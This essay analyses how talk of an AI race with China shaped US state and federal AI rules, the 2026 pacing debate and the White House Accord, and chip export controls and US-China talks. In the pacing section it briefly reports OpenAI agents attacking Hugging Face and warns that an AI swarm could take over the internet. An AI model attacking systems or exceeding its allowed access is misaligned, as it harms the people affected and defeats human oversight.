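In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than about $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for yearly outside audits. The state could have sued a developer that broke the rules if its model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

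Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would help China take the lead. A more serious version of this claim was that developers of open-weight models might stop releasing them for fear of lawsuits over what strangers did with them, and programmers would then turn to Chinese models. Many American firms later adopted Chinese models, but the bill can't have caused this, because it never became law.

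Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in September 2024, in a message that did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them, so it could miss small but dangerous models and give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried about holding back innovation in a state that, by his count, was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. Newsom would probably have vetoed it even if nobody had mentioned China.

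His decision a year later suggests the same conclusion. By September 2025 the talk about China had grown. DeepSeek had alarmed Washington, and the Trump administration had published a plan for winning the race. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 was milder than the bill he had vetoed, leaving out the compulsory audits and the shutdown rule. It was also easier for the industry to accept, and Anthropic endorsed it.

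### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Blocking state rules through federal law or action is called preemption. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI arms race to China. The vote is poor evidence that this warning persuaded members, because the ban was a short section of an enormous tax and spending bill that passed by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the section was there.

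In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed it, as did child-safety campaigners and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support.

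On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. The Republicans who decided the matter had heard the argument about China for weeks, but they cared more about children, artists and states' rights.

Supporters tried again that November, using a defence bill. President Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless America had one federal standard, but Congress left preemption out of that bill as well. In December he signed an executive order that described America as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order also called for a draft federal law that would leave state child safety rules in place, which suggests the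 administration thought concerns about child safety had defeated the ban.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and about a week after the order New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53. In 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. It was still a proposal in July, according to AGORA's database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

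Advocates of preemption also say that companies cannot cope with 50 different sets of rules. That complaint is reasonable, but it supports one set of federal rules, which could be strict, while the argument about China supports weak rules, whether state or federal. Companies that want a single set of weak rules need both arguments, and usually make them together. They would want such rules even without a Chinese rival, so here the race argument mostly made a preference they already had look respectable.

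### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors backed its launch in August 2025, and it raised $125 million that year. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who support safety rules.

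Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group's leaders told reporters that state laws like his would slow America down and help China win. In its advertisements, the group instead attacked Bores for having once worked for Palantir, which sells software to the immigration authorities. The group evidently thought Manhattan Democrats would care more about immigration than about Chinese AI.

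In *AI*, a newsletter post on who will write the next rules, Parekh (2026) writes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh describes the coming federal law as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could add their own rules. The election result probably makes it harder to preempt state rules, though it is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, which most rank below inflation and the economy.

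### The September 2026 dispute

In September 2026 the call to slow AI development came mostly from inside the industry. In July, 1,134 AI laboratory employees had asked the government to build the means to pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

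Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
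2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver.
3. America and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible option for the third step was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to get rival governments to test models before release, and harder still to set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

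Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) stated this condition more bluntly, saying that America could slow down only as much as it could without letting China catch up.

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, but the best Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind. If only American companies slowed down enough to gain even one year, they would lose their lead. The third step of the plan, which is the last and hardest, is therefore more important than its position suggests.

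Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Trump was counting on these companies to win the race, but they were asking for a slower pace of development.

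Trump answered on 13 September from his golf resort in Ireland. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising things he said would not happen. The next day, in a phone call broadcast at a conference where Nvidia's Jensen Huang was speaking, he called the warnings "a hoax".

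Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted AI companies to take the lead on safety, and *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him resisting "some sort of emergency moratorium". Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and his essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

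David Sacks, by then a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied that if the companies' unreleased models were so frightening, they could slow down without "anyone else's permission". His reply did not rely on China. It is a fair answer to a company that wants to slow down by itself, but several companies that want to slow down together may need the antitrust waiver.

Sacks also suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep newcomers out. Trump said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", but the same rules could hardly both protect and bankrupt the same companies.

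In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, shared some of Sacks's suspicion but, unlike Sacks, wanted more regulation. He agreed with Amodei about the danger of commercial competition, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. As the leader, Anthropic would benefit most from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position.

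The argument about China probably did not decide Trump's answer, because he also said that the danger was not real. A president who believes this has no reason to slow down, even if China has no AI at all. The argument is more likely to have decided Johnson's position, because he accepted that AI needed to be safer and gave China as his main reason for keeping Congress out of it. Even so, Congress was already divided over AI and had passed no comprehensive law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. Johnson would have had other reasons to refuse them seven weeks before an election, though the argument about China made refusing easier.

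The argument's clearest effect was on Amodei's own proposal. At the end of November, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. But Amodei ruled out stopping or pausing, and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and Anthropic would lose money in a pause. Even so, he would probably have asked for more without the fear of China.

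Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did ask for more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. He therefore accepts a version of Amodei's condition too, but only after an attempt at a deal has failed.

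### The White House Accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds protections against AI systems gaining unintended access, and a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety.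 Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Johnson suggested on CNN that company leaders meet politicians to find the right balance. After the meeting, he predicted that it would be remembered as one of the most historic ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

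Trump had not changed his mind about China in those two weeks, so the race framing did not rule out safety commitments. It may have influenced which ones he would accept. Auditing whether a company follows its own rules need not slow its research much, whereas a limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei had wanted most, would slow it by design. But a government that simply disliked regulation would also choose audits over a limit. The approaching elections and public alarm over the OpenAI incidents probably affected the timing more than anything China did.

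### The race as an argument for safety

The same framing can support safety measures, most easily those that protect laboratories from theft. A politician who doubts that AI could escape human control can still see that a stolen model helps China, and the guards and passwords that stop Chinese spies also stop criminals.

The race argument has also given the federal government legal powers that it otherwise lacked. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Garekar explains that the administration had to use export control law because America had no safety law for AI. The government held back two of the country's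 most advanced models even though it described AI development as a race.

National security measures tend to be secret, however. An executive order of 2 June 2026 let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review. In September a coalition of advocates complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework for these reviews was confidential. Outsiders cannot judge the tests without knowing what the government tests for.

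Several writers use competition with China to argue for rules as well as for speed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which predates the two essays on pacing, starts from the claim that politics moves far more slowly than AI. Anthropic published the essay with a proposal for binding audits of frontier models, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observed that the essay portrayed AI as a strategic weapon. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists extending the lead over China alongside transparency about AI research and technology for verifying agreements, because a longer lead would give more time to manage risks. Amy Kremer, a Republican campaigner, told Fox News that America needed guardrails "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026).

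Others claim that safe products will win customers. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that people should judge AI companies the way they judge airlines, by whether the planes arrive on time without crashing. This works for airlines because everyone hears about a crash and regulators ground unsafe aircraft. But in the Public First survey, most people who distrusted American AI models used them anyway, and Airbnb and DoorDash adopted Chinese models despite security worries in Washington. Safety may matter more to banks or hospitals, which have more to lose from a failure, but it has not yet determined which models are most widely adopted.

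### Testing "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest account of how the framing works against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race, because each month gained adds more to its security than any reduction in risk would. He does not dispute that countries have security interests in AI, but argues that deregulation fails to serve them for three reasons.

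The first is that leads do not last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The lead is also short when measured in months, though AI that speeds up AI research could change this.

The second is that good rules place little burden on companies and can even help innovation. Most of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and one review found that these generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. By analogy, AI safety rules might encourage better safety techniques, but not necessarily more capable models. Abiri's statement that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" also leaves out the large subsidies that both carmakers received. But the burden depends on the rule, and a company can publish a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, without falling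 months behind.

Finally, he argues that deregulation makes a country less safe. He expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and in the long term AGI that nobody can control. His argument's main weakness is that American rules do not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models anyone can download. Domestic rules would still reduce the danger from the most capable models, which are American, and give defenders some time before others caught up.

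Abiri also claims that the Regulation Sacrifice has become a dominant way of making policy. If so, American governments should have adopted few safety measures since 2022, when he says the idea took hold. They have adopted several:

| Measure | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on reporting safety tests | October 2023 | Yes, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes |
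| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes, from 2027 |
| Ban on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Yes, for about two weeks |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | No |

Abiri's claim fits federal policy better than state policy. The federal measures were temporary or voluntary, while California and New York passed laws that are in force or soon will be. This may be because governors are not responsible for national security, so warnings about China matter less to them. But Democrats run both states, which alone might explain why their governors signed the laws. It is also doubtful that deregulation has been mutual, as his title says, since China has kept its rules on what AI may generate and in 2025 began requiring labels on AI-made content.

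The framing may matter more for bills that nobody introduces than for those that reach a vote. A legislator who expects to hear that a strict rule would help China may propose a mild one, or none. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, but Newsom's objections and industry lobbying are enough to explain the difference. Amodei's essays are the best evidence of the framing's effect on proposals, because in them he states the limit he was working within.

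## How the framing shaped export controls and talks with China

In debates over domestic AI rules, people who brought up China mostly wanted fewer rules, but in chip policy they use the race to defend both restricting and allowing sales to China. President Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China to keep America ahead, and President Trump's officials allowed some of the same sales for the same reason. Both views came up at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI should run on American technology. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, as saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

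### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, above all Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted sales of the machines and expertise needed to make advanced chips. The rules covered foreign factories that used American technology, so Taiwan's TSMC could not make the restricted chips for Chinese customers either.

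BIS gave military reasons for the controls, such as weapons design, and also cited China's surveillance of its own people. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had set out a broader aim in a speech three weeks earlier. He said America had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

Transformer, citing a *WIRED* report, traces the key work on the controls to several people, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines. Chhabra and Buchanan both became technology advisers in the White House. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so the fear of AGI that later spread through Washington cannot explain them, although some of their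 designers had thought about AGI for years.

The first version of the controls had a large gap because it covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia designed chips for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections, and DeepSeek used these to train the model underlying R1. BIS closed the gap a year after issuing the first version. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the policy since 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts".

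| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the best AI chips and on chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls on the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips and the first controls on model weights | Little change, because Trump's BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
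| April to July 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20, then allows them again | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad, and licences for sales to five more countries | Tighter |

### Selling chips to China

Huang's case for selling rests partly on software. Programmers who write AI code for Nvidia's chips cannot easily move it to another company's chips, so every Chinese customer helps keep Nvidia's system the standard. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will learn to use Huawei's chips, and may later export products that depend on those chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to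 our country".

Trump agreed to H200 sales to China in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping and after months of lobbying by Huang. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

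Very few chips arrived for months, and deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 even though more Chinese companies were getting American licences, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. China let in the first H200s in August but required buyers to keep most of their American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

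Sales then rose sharply. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is more than twice the estimated value of all DeepSeek's chips in early 2025. In mid-November Colette Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia after Huang resigned, said the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

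This history weakens the argument that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. That required the Chinese government to let companies rely on the chips, and it chose not to. The sales figures suggest that Chinese companies wanted the chips anyway, so each sale added to China's computing power while the government kept building up the alternative.

Chris Hyams, a former technology executive, argues in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) that an administration truly worried about China would not be arming it with chips. He concludes that the race is a pretext for avoiding regulation. Hyams is on the board of a political group that supports AI safety rules. His argument applies to officials who think the race is to build AGI, but those who think it is for market share can sell chips to China without contradicting themselves.

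### Policy in December 2026

On 16 November BIS published a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of banned chips in other countries' data centres, which they had been able to rent legally. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s provide. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS suspects that chips reach China through those countries.

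The rule's announcement shows how the two theories of the race now coexist. BIS (2026) described the United States as both "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" and determined to keep sensitive technology from threatening its security. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire, 2026). Two of them are the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of a type of chipmaking machine made by the Dutch company ASML.

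Smuggling has become harder for Nvidia to dismiss. In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. On 3 December he told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone.

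Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of AI chips. According to *New York Times* reporting that McGuire cites, it became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, when it had no customers and almost no money. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he did not tell the senators how many it had received. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and favours strict controls, considers that the most important question. Supporters and critics of the controls both need to know how many chips got past them to judge how well they have worked.

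### Whether the controls worked

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese companies with less computing power than they wanted. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek wrote in its report on a model released in December 2025 that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of its best rivals because it was trained with less computing power. These statements are credible because a company gains little by admitting a weakness. Hyams cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies own only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The controls explain only part of the gap with American companies, which also spend far more.

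It is harder to show that the controls slowed the development of Chinese models. Chinese companies have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and the lag has not clearly grown as the rules tightened. Without the controls, they might have caught up, or they might have stayed as far behind because they depend on following others. Redesigned chips, rentals and smuggling also weakened the controls from the start. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The record since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

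The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers, at least by giving them customers. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to nothing, and in August 2026 James described Chinese-made chips as having cornered the market. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and announced targets for self-sufficiency the following year. The controls probably strengthened this policy, mostly by persuading private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent that they could not count on American suppliers.

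Huawei also needed enough manufacturing capacity to supply its customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in making the controls look effective, but Chinese engineers also had trouble with the chips' quality. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's.

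The 2022 ban on exporting advanced chips to China creates demand for Chinese chips, but the accompanying ban on chipmaking machines makes them hard to produce. Allowing H200 sales and keeping the ban on machines reduces that demand, though it also immediately gives Chinese laboratories more computing power. A government that expects AGI within two or three years should care most about this immediate effect, while one that expects competition to last for decades has more reason to worry about creating a rival industry.

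### A lead as room to slow down

Chip controls can also be a safety measure. Suppose a chip shortage limits Chinese laboratories to nine months' worth of progress a year. American laboratories could then let their lead grow by three months every year, or they could slow down by a quarter and keep their current lead. This makes controls attractive to people who want American companies to slow down but do not expect China to agree to do the same.

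Using export controls to lengthen the lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. The Trump administration has so far combined its controls with faster development at home, and a company with a longer lead may prefer to use it to win customers. Controls could also make China more hostile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if the follower's dislike of losing does not grow in proportion.

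Hyams expects Chinese laboratories to slow down if American ones do, because they depend heavily on distilling American models. If so, export controls matter less for this purpose.

Controls also affect how easily governments could verify a future agreement to limit AI. As long as a few companies under American influence make nearly all the best chips, inspectors can find out roughly where the chips are. Chips that China makes for itself are harder to count. Strict controls could slow China's progress in AI now but, by pushing it to make more of its own chips, make a treaty harder to enforce in ten years.

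### Two accounts of damage to cooperation

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting brought up the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

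This remark came from one unnamed person and reached the public through two others, and people at such conferences may have diplomatic reasons to blame American rhetoric. The claim is plausible, since an official who proposes to hold back Chinese companies has to explain why America is not holding back its own. But China did not visibly retreat from regulation. At the same conference, three days after the Plan's release, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and China's rules on labelling AI-made content took effect that September. If the line did harm, it may have hurt stricter proposals that never became public.

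At a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer. Doug Kelly, whose American Edge Project is funded by Meta, said Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

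The episode shows that an American politician who appears with Chinese experts can expect critics to invoke the AI race, although Republicans criticise Sanders for many things. Sanders went ahead with the panel. The criticism may have deterred other politicians from similar appearances, but the story contains no example of one who stayed away.

### The talks that took place anyway

That spring, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September.

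Officials who believed in the race still thought some risks were worth discussing with China. The Biden administration, which had imposed the chip controls, held talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment the National Security Commission on AI had recommended in 2021.

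At the September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives the White House account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
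| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel | A bilateral channel |

The White House and Xinhua accounts match closely except on the name. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept using "AI". More seriously, neither side defined an incident, so a government whose laboratory had lost control of a model could decide that this did not count as one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what either side would have to tell the other.

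The race limited what Trump would agree to, by his own account. He was reluctant to add guardrails at the September meeting because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, supported the dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance". Kratsios objects to international control of any kind, and could do so even if China had no AI industry.

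Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described friction over the rule but also a brief hug, and the leaders planned to meet again in December. Chip controls and talks can therefore go on at the same time, although analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) thought the new curbs would test the relationship.

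Accounts differ on what Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails that Xinhua does not mention, while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) stresses Trump's opposition to global rules. The Chinese government would have had good reason to publicize an agreement on guardrails, so its silence suggests that the two leaders agreed on little beyond the general idea.

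Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines. Rivalry might explain why the US and Chinese governments did not sign, but most other governments did not sign either.

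### Whether race talk has provoked China

Transformer repeats Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. Confirming this would require seeing China do what a race to AGI requires, such as taking central control of computing power, making AGI a national goal with a target date, hiding its best models or dropping safety rules to save time. These changes would have to follow American race talk, and ideally Chinese officials would cite that talk as a reason. They would also have to be a response to the talk rather than to chip controls or American companies' progress.

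Little of this has happened in public. China has not centralised its computing power, and most of its leading models remain open. Its five-year plan of March 2026, which came after the Action Plan, mentions AGI only as something to explore. Alibaba announced that it was pursuing superintelligence two months after the Action Plan, but it was more likely following American companies, which had already been announcing the same goal. Chinese officials have also continued to call for control of AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and needed tighter regulation, according to Hyams. China has also limited imports of H200 chips, which does not suggest that it is in a hurry.

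China has reacted most clearly to American actions. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. The export controls had then been in force for two and a half years, and the Action Plan was still three months away. The pattern resembles a spiral: American officials who feared losing a race restricted chips, China put more effort into making its own, and members of Congress now want to tighten the existing controls on chipmaking machines. China had planned for self-sufficiency before the controls, so they did not start this contest, but each side's moves give the other a reason to continue.
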